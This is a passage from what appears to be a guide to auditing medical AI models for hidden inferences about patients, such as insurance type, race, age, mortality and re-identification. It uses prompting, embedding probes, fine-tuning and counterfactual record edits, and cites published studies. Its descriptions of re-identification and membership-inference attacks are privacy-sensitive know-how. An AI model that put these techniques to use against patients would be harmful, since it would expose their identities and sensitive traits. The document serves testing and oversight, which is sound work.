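Diagnoses and prognoses outside the intended use can cause harm whether or not they are accurate. A false diagnosis may lead to unnecessary tests, while an accurate prognosis may influence who is offered treatment. According to ICT&health's *AI reads biological ageing from routine chest X-rays* (2025), a model called CXR-Age estimated how fast the body was ageing in a study of 2,097 adults, often more accurately than established DNA-based measures. A drafting system with this ability might describe two patients with similar lungs differently because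 one seemed older.

Treatment advice is riskier still, because a busy doctor may act on it immediately. It can also be wrong even when the diagnosis is right, since the data may not include the patient's allergies or wishes.

Personal traits matter mainly because they can affect how a system treats people. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) distinguished public from private insurance with an AUC of about 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 on CheXpert. Their 2025 preprint reports that they used only X-rays labelled as normal and, because most older Americans have public insurance, only patients under 65. It also reports that age, race and sex together gave an AUC of no more than 0.59, and that a network trained on randomly shuffled labels performed at chance. The experiments do not establish whether the signal comes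 from the patients' bodies or from the equipment and care they receive.

A model that can infer a trait may not use it. But MIT describes a study of X-ray models in which those that predicted demographics more accurately also had larger gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. This is a correlation, but it justifies testing whether a model can infer race, sex and age, even though no clinician needs it to.

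Re-identification means linking a supposedly anonymous record to a person. *Keyed Nonlinear Transform* (2026) cites a network that judged whether two chest X-rays came from the same patient with an AUC of 0.994. Attempts to disguise the images have partly succeeded. One distortion method lowered the AUC of a re-identification attack from 0.818 to 0.577, according to *LAPIS* (2026).

A model can acquire this ability without being trained for it. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) tested five encoders that had not been trained to recognise individuals. They compared each brain scan's embedding with those of all other scans in the same collection. With the most revealing encoder, the closest match came from the same person up to 99% of the time in one collection and over 90% in another. The collections held only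 69 and 150 people, and every scan had a true match, so matching scans would be harder for an attacker with a large hospital's data.

Some inferences are worth testing for because they could help patients. *Encoding of Demographic and Anatomical Information* (Pal, Chellappa and Umair, 2025) predicts severe thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber from a chest X-ray, which is cheaper and more widely available than the ultrasound scan doctors normally use. *Prediction of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus From Chest X-Rays* (Lagari, Farooq and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing diabetes model on 39,908 patients in Chicago. The X-ray model alone had an AUC of 0.792, compared with 0.766 for body-mass index and demographic details. Combining the X-ray model with those details gave 0.808.

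The same inference can be helpful or harmful depending on who uses it. UCSF's *A Series of CXR-Based Deep Learning Models to Predict Future Healthcare Costs* presents cost prediction as a way to find hidden information about patients' health and social risks. A hospital could use these predictions to offer support early, but an insurer could use them to avoid expensive patients. The list should therefore record the use that makes each inference worth testing.

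### A simple ranking rule

The team can rate each candidate from 1 to 3 on four questions and calculate

score = severity × plausibility × patients exposed ÷ cost of labels

Severity is the harm if someone misuses or wrongly trusts the inference. For a beneficial inference, it is what patients lose if nobody uses it. Plausibility is 1 for a reasoned guess, 2 if published models make the inference only weakly or only under artificial conditions, and 3 if they make it well from similar data. Exposure is 1 if few patients are at risk, 2 if some are, and 3 if most are. The label score is 1 if the hospital already holds the labels, 2 if it has to link or supplement its records, and 3 if it has to collect new information or pay experts to review cases.

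For the hypothetical drafting system, which now receives X-rays, laboratory results and clinical notes, death within a year scores highest as an inference to test for. An estimate of that risk could affect the care of almost any patient, and published models predict death in hospital well from similar data. Labels for death within a year require some outside records.

Insurance type comes second because the labels are already in the billing system. Re-identification is serious and well documented, but it threatens only patients whose images or embeddings leave the hospital. Specialists would have to review each case to test for advice on antibiotics, because the records show what doctors prescribed, not what they should have prescribed.

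Inferring undisclosed heavy drinking is a candidate combined-input capability. Old rib fractures on an X-ray, enlarged red blood cells and abnormal liver tests each have other explanations, but together they suggest heavy drinking. If the team finds no published model that makes this inference, it rates plausibility at 1.

| Candidate | Kind | Severity | Plausibility | Exposure | Label cost | Score |
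|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | Prognosis | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 13.5 |
| Public or private insurance | Personal trait | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Undiagnosed type 2 diabetes | Possible benefit | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Match with the same patient's other X-rays | Re-identification | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Whether to start antibiotics | Treatment advice | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Undisclosed heavy drinking | Personal trait | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

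These scores are rough judgements. If the team rated insurance type 3 for severity instead of 2, its score would rise to 18 and it would rank first. The rule also gives higher scores to inferences whose labels are easy to obtain and to those that researchers have already studied, mostly with one data type at a time. A team that followed it mechanically would never test for heavy drinking. The team should therefore run at least a small preliminary test on every candidate with a severity of 3, and reserve a place on the list for a combined-input candidate whatever its score.

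Regulators rank risks differently because they usually start with a known function. European device law defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. FDA's proposed scheme for generative devices combines potential harm with autonomy, which ranges from supplying information to acting alone, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Here the team doesn't yet know whether the capability exists, so it rates plausibility separately. It can still account for autonomy by giving a higher severity rating to any inference that could reach a patient without a clinician checking it.

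### Fixed lists and open-ended search

With a fixed list, the team tests the same inferences on the same cases each time. It can then compare this year's model with last year's, or one hospital's configuration with another's, but it will miss any capability that nobody thought to list.

An open-ended search checks which of a wide range of facts in the records the system can predict. Wu and colleagues did something close to this with CT scans. They trained a model on scans and reports from 38,317 patients, then tested whether its representation of a scan could predict 221 diagnoses recorded in a different set of patients. With a simple classifier for each diagnosis, the average AUC was 0.709.

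They also extracted 376,194 short observations from the radiology reports and checked which one most closely matched what each classifier had learned. A phrase describing calcium in the aorta and coronary arteries ranked first for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depressive disorder. Calcium builds up in arteries with age, so several of these classifiers were probably estimating age or general ill health. An open-ended search can therefore count one new capability as 20. Before adding a result to the list, the team should check whether the system predicts the diagnosis better than age and sex do.

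Chance alone would flag about 11 of 221 diagnoses at a 5% false-alarm rate, so the team must retest any promising result on new patients. A search of diagnosis codes also covers only what someone recorded, so it would miss a model's ability to detect drinking that patients never disclosed.

There is little evidence on how to divide testing time between the fixed list and open-ended search. A hospital could reasonably start by spending about three quarters of its time on the list. It should do most of the searching at release and after a new data connection or a major model update, when surprises are most likely. Manufacturers can search more widely because they have more computing power and may have data from several hospitals. The testing team can add confirmed discoveries to the fixed list, but it should keep the old items long enough to compare results over time.

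### The capability families of Kellogg and colleagues

Kellogg and colleagues offer a ready-made list for language models in healthcare. They propose organising oversight around eight families of capability:

- summarisation, such as writing discharge notes
- information extraction, such as finding patients for a trial
- classification, such as sorting patients' messages or predicting outcomes
- decision support and question answering
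- simplification, such as rewriting instructions for patients
- translation
- information retrieval, such as searching the literature
- safety guardrails, such as detecting another model's false statements.

Many hospital tasks rely on the same family of inferences, so a hospital can pool warning signs across those tasks. A team can also use these families to decide how to test, because a model's summary might include an inference that the model refuses to give in answer to a question.

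The scheme's families are less useful for deciding what to test for, because they describe operations on text rather than conclusions about patients. Predicting death and assigning a billing code both count as classification, though the consequences are very different. No family covers describing or measuring an image. The scheme includes checks for unequal performance between groups of patients, but these don't show whether a model can tell which group a patient belongs to. Digital Health Insights describes a possible FDA "board exam" for generative devices, which would also test broad competence.

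A bigger gap is that the scheme treats a model that answers a question from the notes alone the same as one that needs both the notes and an X-ray. A team could fix this by describing each test by its inference, family and inputs, for example "death within a year, by question answering, from X-ray and laboratory results".

Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that their list of families is probably incomplete. They advise hospitals to make a team responsible for scanning the literature for new capabilities, and to give staff a way to report gaps. They also warn that automated measures will lag behind new capabilities, so people will have to do more of the early checking.

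### Where labels come from

Existing record fields are the easiest source of labels, but a team still has to decide how to interpret them. MIMIC-IV may contain different insurance types for the same patient. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) uses the type that appears most often across the patient's admissions, while Chen and colleagues used the one that implied the lowest socioeconomic status. Fewer than 8% of patients had more than one type, so the choice probably matters little here, but a team that changed its definition between two tests could mistake the effect of the new definition for a change in the model.

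*Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) notes that self-reported race is an imperfect proxy for genetic ancestry and also reflects social conditions and healthcare. A model that predicts recorded race may therefore be detecting any of these three.

Combining fields helps with diagnoses. Lagari and colleagues counted patients as diabetic if they had a diagnosis code, a blood test showing high long-term sugar levels, or a prescription for a diabetes drug. Even so, patients with undiagnosed diabetes would count as healthy. If the model correctly flagged them, the test would count those flags as false alarms, which is a serious problem when the aim is to find undiagnosed disease. The hospital could offer blood tests to a random sample of patients without a diagnosis, which is why the table gives diabetes a label cost of 2.

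A hospital can check predictions against later outcomes, but it has to wait for them. Lagari and colleagues also followed 19,671 patients without diabetes at the time of the X-ray, excluding anyone diagnosed in the first 90 days because they might already have had it. The X-ray model's AUC for diabetes within three years was 0.695. A hospital can avoid the wait by running today's system on old X-rays, as long as it removes any notes or results dated after the X-ray.

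Linked registries can fill the gaps in a hospital's follow-up. A death registry records patients who died at home, and a cancer registry records tumours that another hospital diagnosed. Linking requires names or other identifiers, and mistaken matches produce wrong labels. Testing whether a model can re-identify patients requires no outside source, since the hospital already knows which X-rays belong to the same patient.

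### Limits on collecting sensitive labels

To test whether a system can infer heavy drinking, the hospital needs to know which patients drink heavily. It would have to create a record that those patients might want to avoid, and a leak of that record could do more harm than the model. Patients who told a doctor about their drinking to get treatment did not necessarily agree to let the hospital use that information to test software.

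Research rules provide some protection. An ethics board approved Lagari and colleagues' study, which used de-identified hospital records. Chen and colleagues used existing research datasets and state that their study needed no approval. A hospital that tests its own product may regard the work as quality control instead of research, but it should still seek independent review because the risk to patients is the same.

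European law sets stricter limits on "special categories" of personal data, which include health, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, added Article 4a to the EU AI Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, this article allows exceptional use of such data to detect and correct bias. Providers of high-risk systems may use the data only as far as strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not serve the purpose, according to DLA Piper.

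Article 4a fits a test of whether a system treats ethnic groups unequally, but it less clearly covers a test of whether the system can infer ethnicity. A provider could argue that the second test helps to explain the first, but this argument would not work for a trait it wanted to test purely to protect privacy. It would then need another legal basis under data protection law, which the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms still applies alongside the Act. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) argues that the Omnibus already weakens or complicates the safeguards on special-category data.

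Removing names, or replacing scans with embeddings, does not necessarily make a test set anonymous. Bajar and colleagues cite recent European guidance that anonymous data must not allow anyone to isolate a person's record, link it to another or infer facts about the person. The embeddings in their study allowed linkage and could be used to infer patients' sex with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%.

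A team should therefore look for a less intrusive test first. It could use a research dataset whose participants agreed to this kind of testing, or recruit volunteers. If it must use patients' records, a separate group can hold the labels, return only the overall scores and delete the labels afterwards. For some traits, even this may be too intrusive. The hospital can instead assume that the system has the capability and restrict its inputs and outputs.

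## Probing and prompting a model for capabilities it does not display

Once the team has a list of inferences to test and some patients for whom it knows the true answers, it can start testing. The product's ordinary output provides little evidence, because a radiology draft rarely mentions a patient's insurance or chance of dying within a year. The team can instead ask the product directly, which requires only a user's login. With access to the model's embeddings, it can train a probe, a small classifier that tests whether the embeddings contain a given fact. If the team is also allowed to alter the model, it can train the model further on a few labelled cases and check whether the model learns to make the inference.

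### Encoded, stated and used

People who say that a model "knows" a patient's age may mean that a simple classifier can recover age from the model's embeddings, or that the model can state the age when asked. They may also mean that the model uses age in its ordinary work, so that the wording of a draft changes with the patient's age even when the lungs look the same.

A model must encode a fact to use it, but it can encode a fact without using it or being able to state it. A filter can also stop a product from stating a trait that still affects its drafts.

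If a model encodes a patient trait, that is a concern when a hospital shares the model's embeddings or a company builds another product on them. If the model can state the trait, any curious user could ask about any patient. If it uses the trait, it could change reports for patients nobody asked about.

### Prompting the deployed product

Suppose the team wants to know whether the hypothetical drafting system can tell if a patient has public or private insurance. The team picks 100 patients with each type, all under 65, and gives the system the same inputs it would receive in normal use. It opens a new session for each patient and asks the system for the chance, from 0 to 100, that the patient has public insurance. The team asks for a number instead of a yes or no so that it can calculate an AUC. It asks each question several times and averages the answers, since a language model's answer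 may vary between runs.

With 100 patients in each group, a system that has no information about insurance could easily score between 0.42 and 0.58 by chance. With 1,000 in each group, the range narrows to roughly 0.475 to 0.525.

The wording of a question can greatly affect how well a model performs. Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, here means trying different phrasings, adding a few worked examples, or asking the system to describe the image before it answers. *MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, 2026) cites work in which rewording a prompt without changing its meaning changed a language model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In the paper's own tests on medical images, moving the correct answer within the list of options changed accuracy by up to 10 points. The team should shuffle the options and choose its wording on one set of patients, then report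 the result on another. If it tries 20 wordings and reports the best score on the same patients, it will probably overstate what the system can do.

Some studies deliberately word every prompt the same way. *Can vision-language models estimate patient age?* gave ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot the same sentence with every dental X-ray, to imitate a dentist who simply asks for an estimate. A fixed prompt makes the products easy to compare, but a more persistent user might get better answers.

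A good score shows that the product can state the inference as currently configured, and that anyone with the same access could obtain it. The team still has to find out where the answer came from, because a clinical note may name the insurer or the question may give a hint. Models can also answer questions about images without relying on them, as the titles of *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) and *Hearsay* (2026), subtitled "Vision-Language Medical Diagnoses Without an Image", indicate. A simple check is to ask the same questions with the image removed or replaced by another patient's. If the AUC stays the same, the system is not getting the answer from the X-ray.

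A poor score may mean that the model lacks the capability, but it may also mean that the team prompted it badly, that a filter blocked the answer, or that the model encodes the trait being tested but cannot express it. The team should count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a refusal is evidence about the safeguard and provides very little about the model behind it.

### General models asked for age and sex

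There is little 2026 evidence on general models that researchers simply prompted to infer traits such as patients' age and sex, and the results are mostly poor. *AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography*, a study of wrist fractures, also tested how well five general models inferred age and sex from the X-rays. It ran each model five times, for a total of 250 observations per model. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest average age error, at 13.0 years, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 14.2. The other three were wrong by 19 to 21 years on average.

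Accuracy in identifying patients' sex ranged from 43.6% to 64.4%. Since 56% of the patients were male, a model that always answered "male" would have scored 56%, and only two of the five models did better. Even the best result, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, is weak evidence of a capability. The 250 observations over five runs imply about 50 separate cases, so the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.

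Eye images gave a similar result a year earlier. In *LMOD+* (2025), openly available models scored close to 50% for sex and close to 25% for age group, about what guessing would give. The test shows that these models could not state a patient's sex when asked without examples. *LMOD+* acknowledges that networks trained for the task had predicted sex from photographs of the retina, so such images do contain the information. The models might still encode a patient's sex, and it might still affect their diagnoses, so *LMOD+* goes too far in interpreting the scores as no detectable demographic bias.

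### Training a probe on embeddings

To train a probe, the team freezes the model so that its weights cannot change, runs each patient's data through it and saves the embedding. It divides the patients into a training group and a test group, with all of a patient's images in the same group. It then fits a classifier to the training group, usually a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of the trait as

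p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the embedding, w is a list of weights (one for each number in the embedding) and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b. The AUC on the test group then measures how well the probe can recover the trait.

A probe takes little compute to train, but the team needs the model's embeddings, which a hospital that buys a finished product rarely sees. The team also needs enough labelled patients. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used up to 1,000 labelled examples for each probe, and other studies have used tens of thousands of scans. The number matters because embeddings are long. If an embedding contains 1,408 numbers and the team has 500 patients, a linear classifier can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random, so the team can judge the probe only by its score on held-out patients.

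A high score on held-out patients shows that the embeddings encode the trait, or something closely associated with it, in a form that is easy to extract, but not that the product can state or use the trait. A low score may mean that the information is absent, in another layer of the model, or in a form that a linear classifier cannot read. Nourbakhsh and colleagues checked each layer by training a separate probe on it, then chose the best probe using patients who were not in the final test.

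Their study is also the clearest evidence that models encode answers they do not state. They gave general and medical models multiple-choice questions about images from three public collections and recorded the models' answers. They then trained probes to predict the correct option from the models' internal numbers.

| Model | Average accuracy when prompted | Average accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
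| InternVL3-1B | 67.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-4B | 57.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemma-27B | 69.0% | 82.0% |

The larger Gemma model outscored the smaller one by 12 points when prompted but by less than 3 points when probed. Much of its apparent advantage may therefore come from how well it expresses answers rather than from what it encodes. An overseer who approved a small model because it answered badly could underestimate what it encodes.

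The comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled questions of the same kind while the models were given no examples. Some of the gap probably arises because a probe can learn which answers usually go with certain questions in the test, without learning anything about the patient. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also cite a study in which probes recovered up to 87% of the performance that language models had lost on clinical questions through safety training, so a model taught to refuse can still contain the information.

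### What probes have found in scans

Zheng, Jacobs and Parekh (2024), in *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings*, tested Google's CT Foundation, a tool that converts a three-dimensional scan into 1,408 numbers. Using chest scans from a US lung-screening trial of people aged 55 to 74, they trained simple classifiers on 52,696 scans from 10,299 participants and tested them on 11,421 scans from 2,199 others.

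For sex, the best classifier reached an AUC of 0.998 and an accuracy of 99.3%, which leaves no reasonable doubt that the embeddings encode it. They also encode age, but less well than the typical error of 3.8 years suggests, because the participants were close in age. Their ages had a standard deviation of about 5.1 years, so predicting the average age for everyone would have given an error of about 5.1 years on the same measure. The embeddings therefore explained a little under half of the variation in age.

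The race result has the opposite problem. Zheng and colleagues concluded that their models did not predict race accurately, because accuracy averaged only 47.1% across three groups. The classifier correctly identified 98.9% of White participants, but only 17.6% of Black and 24.8% of Asian participants. About 94% of participants were White, so a classifier trained to minimize errors will label almost everyone White. The AUC, which depends only on ranking, averaged 0.878, so the embeddings evidently contained considerable information associated with race that the accuracy figure did not reflect. The AUC estimate is imprecise because the test set included only 330 scans of Black participants and 153 of Asian participants.

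Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, avoided this imbalance. They studied CheXzero, a model that learned from chest X-rays and their reports without any labels for disease or demographics. They chose 480 X-rays from MIMIC with equal numbers in each group for sex, age and race. They froze the model and fitted a logistic regression to its second-to-last layer. The AUC was 0.92 for identifying female patients, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40, and 0.78 for Black patients. Three radiologists with over ten years' experience judged the same X-rays. They did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than guessing on race.

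The comparison shows that a radiologist checking a draft cannot be expected to notice such traits. It was uneven, though, because the probe was trained on labelled examples and the radiologists had no practice. Yang and colleagues also found that the model missed disease in some groups more often than radiologists did. They suggest that the encoded traits could explain this, but the probe result alone cannot establish that.

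Probes can also recover facts that an image does not obviously show. *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings*, a workshop paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined embeddings of X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, produced by two models, CXR Foundation and BiomedCLIP. It reports that classifiers could reliably infer age, sex, ethnicity and insurance type from the embeddings. Chen and colleagues had trained whole networks to recognise insurance type from X-rays. The workshop paper suggests that embeddings from existing foundation models already contain some of the same information, so a company that stores only embeddings may still be storing information related to its patients' finances.

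To test for re-identification, the probe compares two embeddings and judges whether they came from the same person. *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature* describes an earlier network trained for this purpose, which searched a test set of 25,596 chest X-rays for the closest match to each one. The match came from the same patient 99.6% of the time with full-size images and 97.5% of the time with images shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. Bajar and colleagues showed with brain scans that models can acquire this ability without being trained for it. In *Revealing Eye-dentity*, Seibel, Brügge and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on features of retinal scans from frozen foundation models, both general and specialist, and they report that the features allow re-identification. They also tested pairs of scans from different devices, which matters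 because a match within one device could depend on that device's quirks.

### Controls for a probe

A probe can score well for reasons unrelated to the capability of interest. One control is to shuffle the labels among the patients, train the probe again and test it on the held-out group. There is nothing to learn from shuffled labels, so the AUC should be near 0.5. The team repeats this perhaps 100 times and checks that the real score is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. All of a patient's images should get the same shuffled label, so that if a patient has accidentally ended up in both the training and held-out groups, a probe that recognises the patient will score above chance, which reveals the mistake.

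Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used a related control that shows how misleading an uncontrolled score can be. They tested whether someone could tell which patients a model had trained on, an attack called membership inference. They trained 200 small classifiers on chest X-ray embeddings, each with a random half of the patients, and gave every patient an AUC for how detectable their membership was. When they assigned membership at random, so there was nothing to detect, 1% of patients still had AUCs above about 0.606. With thousands of patients, many with several images, some will look exposed by chance.

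Another control is to apply the same probe to a model that cannot have learned the trait. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, probed four networks for race on CheXpert. Two had been trained to detect disease, one of them only on images from White patients. The third had been trained only to classify everyday photographs, and the fourth was untrained, with random weights.

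| Network under the probe | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, untrained | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs did as well as the medical ones. The X-rays contain information about race, and almost any reasonable set of image features preserves enough of it for a probe to detect. An AUC of 0.78 is therefore no evidence that a network learned about race by learning to detect disease. Yang and colleagues also reported 0.78 for Black patients, but they used a different dataset and a balanced sample, so the match may be a coincidence. Without a baseline on the same images, it is hard to tell how much of the signal CheXzero had learned.

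For a hospital, the simplest baseline is a classifier that predicts the trait without the image, using only the scanner model, the patient's position and the department that ordered the X-ray. *FairLLaVA* (2026) notes that such factors correlate with demographics. If emergency patients at one hospital are more often uninsured and usually have their X-rays on a portable machine, a probe for insurance may actually be detecting the machine. To check for this, the team can repeat the test within one scanner type and one position, cover the corners of the image where technicians place letters and labels, and try patients from another hospital.

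A team that can only prompt a model has less to inspect. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) present a method for identifying which visual concepts matter to a model's answers. They developed it mainly on photographs of skin lesions, after finding unexpected gaps between demographic groups when they put worked examples in the prompt. Adding examples to improve elicitation may therefore change the behaviour the team wants to measure.

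A capability that relies on a marker can still cause harm, because the product can infer the trait from the hospital's own X-rays if they carry that marker.

The team should also check whether the model's training data included the test patients. RAD-DINO, one of the encoders that Askari and Golnari used, was trained on images from CheXpert, so they treat its results on that collection as an upper bound. A hospital can avoid this problem by testing on its own recent patients.

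### Further training on a small labelled set

Further training resembles probing, except that it can change the model's own weights. The team trains a copy of the model on labelled cases, adjusting the weights to reduce its errors, and then tests the copy on new patients. To do this, the team needs the model's weights or a supplier's service that lets customers train a private version.

The labelled set can be very small if the model already has useful features. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2022) cites a chest X-ray foundation model that reached an AUC of 0.95 for tuberculosis after task-specific training on only 45 X-rays. With 528 X-rays, the same model predicted outcomes after COVID-19 more accurately when its developers froze most of it than when they retrained all of it, so a team with few cases should try both approaches.

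If the altered copy succeeds, anyone with the same access and a few dozen or a few hundred labels could probably build the capability. The released product may still have lacked it, since the model may have learned it from the new labels. The team can give a general image model the same training and compare the results. If both models learn equally fast, the capability comes from the images, and the medical model contributes little.

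A failure here is stronger evidence that the capability is absent than a failed prompt is, because the team has trained the model on the task and given it a way to express the answer. But that evidence applies only to the number of cases and the training method the team used. A team that gave a model 50 examples of heavy drinkers and saw no improvement would not know whether 5,000 would help.

Training on patient data also creates a privacy risk, because the altered model may reveal whose data it was trained on. In Askari and Golnari's experiment, membership inference against a linear classifier on RAD-DINO embeddings had an AUC of 0.694. Against a larger classifier on the same embeddings, the AUC was 0.907, although the two classifiers detected disease about equally well. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2026) describes attacks on models built from seven medical datasets. Many of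 the attacks failed, but some patients could be linked to the training data with nearly 100% certainty. A team should therefore prefer the simplest classifier that works and delete the altered copies when it has finished.

A probe for demographics cannot replace a membership test. Askari and Golnari compared how clearly the embeddings encoded each patient's sex, race and age with how exposed that patient was to membership inference. They found that all 72 associations on CheXpert were close enough to zero to count as equivalent to none.

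### Testing whether a trait influences the output

Gichoya and colleagues suggested that disease models use race, based partly on a probe in which they froze a network trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer to recognise race. Glocker and colleagues argued in 2021 that such a result cannot support this suggestion. A successful probe is necessary to show that a model uses a trait, but it is not sufficient. For example, suppose an embedding has only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the disease score is their sum, h₁ + h₂. Their difference, h₁ − h₂, is positive for women and negative for men, and is unrelated to the sum. A probe can then identify sex perfectly, even though a patient's sex does not help predict the disease score.

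Their own approach combined several tests on networks that detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays. They first measured differences in performance, setting the decision threshold so that 20% of all patients without a given label wrongly received it. On CheXpert, the rate for Black patients was 3 percentage points higher for the label "no finding", which means the network more often classified them as healthy when they were not. For fluid around the lungs, their rate was 4 points lower.

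Such gaps can arise because the groups differ in age or disease rates. Glocker and colleagues therefore resampled the test patients to balance the racial groups in number, age and disease. The gap for "no finding" on CheXpert then seemed to vanish, so the network was probably not treating the groups differently on that label. But the network was still worse at detecting fluid in Black patients.

They then trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. Disease detection hardly changed, although the extra labels might have improved it if race helped to predict disease. This network also recognised race much better than a probe on the ordinary disease network did, with an average AUC about 0.17 higher. The ordinary network therefore encoded race much more weakly than it could have.

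Lastly, they examined the embeddings themselves using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of embeddings varies most. If patients of different races were spread out along the same direction as sick and healthy patients, race and disease would be entangled. The plots showed this kind of pattern for age, but no obvious sign of it for race or sex. Statistical tests found some association between race and the final scores, including the score for fluid in Black patients.

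Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the networks used race, but warned that their methods could miss weak effects. This qualified finding is much closer to what an overseer needs to know than a single number would be. The answer can also differ between models. In their 2022 study, they applied the same inspection to a commercial-style foundation model available only through a programming interface. In the directions that mainly captured disease, 10 of 12 comparisons between sexes or racial groups showed significant differences, against 4 of 12 for an ordinary disease network. Classifiers built on the foundation model also did worse for some groups. Their detection scores for fluid around the lungs were 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than each classifier's own average.

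### Changing one fact and comparing the answers

When a trait appears in text, the team can test its influence more directly by changing only that fact in the record and comparing the two outputs. *MedQA-MM* (2026) did this by adding one social or demographic descriptor to cases that include images. In the case of a 52-year-old woman with breathlessness and weight loss, mentioning race or ethnicity changed GPT-5.4-mini's diagnosis. The paper presents only its most striking cases, so they show that such changes happen but not how often.

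Language models can change their answers even when the patient's record stays the same, so a test that compares answers across records needs a control. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) compares every difference with the variation between a model's repeated answers to the same prompt. It also separates explicit labels from names that only suggest a patient's background. The paper predicted that names would change the answers but labels would not, since a model may have learned to be careful only when race is stated openly.

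The wording of a product's prompts can also determine whether a patient's demographics affect the model's accuracy. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested three models on 286 cases, each in eight versions that differed only in the patient's race and sex. Basic prompts produced ten significant differences in accuracy between groups, while prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning produced none. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between prompting styles. A manufacturer that checked only overall accuracy after rewriting a prompt could therefore fail to notice that patients' race had begun to affect the answers.

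*Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (Turk, 2026) tested whether six models change their recommendations when a clinical fact changes and they ought to respond. The study used 224 cancer cases, all in text. Turk defined 12 kinds of edit in advance and specified the change each should cause. For example, if an edit turned a tumour from HER2-positive to HER2-negative, the model should stop recommending drugs that target HER2. Another language model compared the recommendations before and after each edit. It gave 1 for a correct change, 0.5 if the model acknowledged the new fact but kept its advice, and 0 for no change. Turk compared these scores with a conventional measure of how well the original recommendations match those of expert oncologists.

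| Model | Match with experts | Response to all edits | Response to a failed earlier treatment | Response to changed surgical history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.610 | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.082 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | 0.432 | 0.770 | 0.119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.575 | 0.394 | 0.766 | 0.083 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.575 | 0.309 | 0.582 | 0.039 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.548 | 0.439 | 0.794 | 0.142 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.480 | 0.473 | 0.868 | 0.172 |

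Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 match the experts equally well overall, but they differ clearly when an edit adds a treatment that has already failed. Grok 4.20 ranked last on the conventional score and first on response to edits. A hospital choosing between these models on the overall score would not see these differences.

Turk describes the two rankings as nearly opposite, but with only six models the correlation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). The very low scores for surgical history should also be treated with caution. Medical professionals reviewed 49 of these tests, and at least one reviewer judged 29 of them medically incoherent, for instance because the edit gave a curative operation to a patient whose cancer had already spread. A model that sensibly ignored such an edit scored 0. Other edits deleted an operation from one part of the record while the notes still referred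 to it. Turk reports that the low scores persist in the coherent cases, but there are only 20 of these. Turk also wrote all the rules, and no independent clinician had vetted them.

The study's design is still useful. A team that edits records should have a clinician read the edited versions, and should credit a model that points out a contradiction. It should also test the product as deployed. When Turk let the models look up parts of the record themselves, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for surgical history rose from 0.070 to 0.273 on a matched set of tests, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.050 even though it looked up the same sections.

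This method cannot easily test traits that appear only in images, because nobody knows how to edit an X-ray to change only the patient's apparent race. For those traits, the indirect tests of Glocker and colleagues are still the better option.

### Who has made these discoveries

The researchers who made these findings had large collections of scans, labels for the traits they wanted to test and, for the probes, the models' embeddings. They do not credit any of the discoveries to routine surveillance by a hospital, manufacturer or regulator.

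Part of the reason may be that hospitals and manufacturers hold different data. A hospital has the labels but rarely sees the embeddings, while a manufacturer can produce the embeddings but may not know which patients were poor, were pregnant or died within a year. One solution is for the manufacturer to supply software that computes the embeddings inside the hospital, where staff can train the probes and send back only the scores. Neither side would then have to send patients' records or embeddings to the other.

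## Testing each data type alone and in combination

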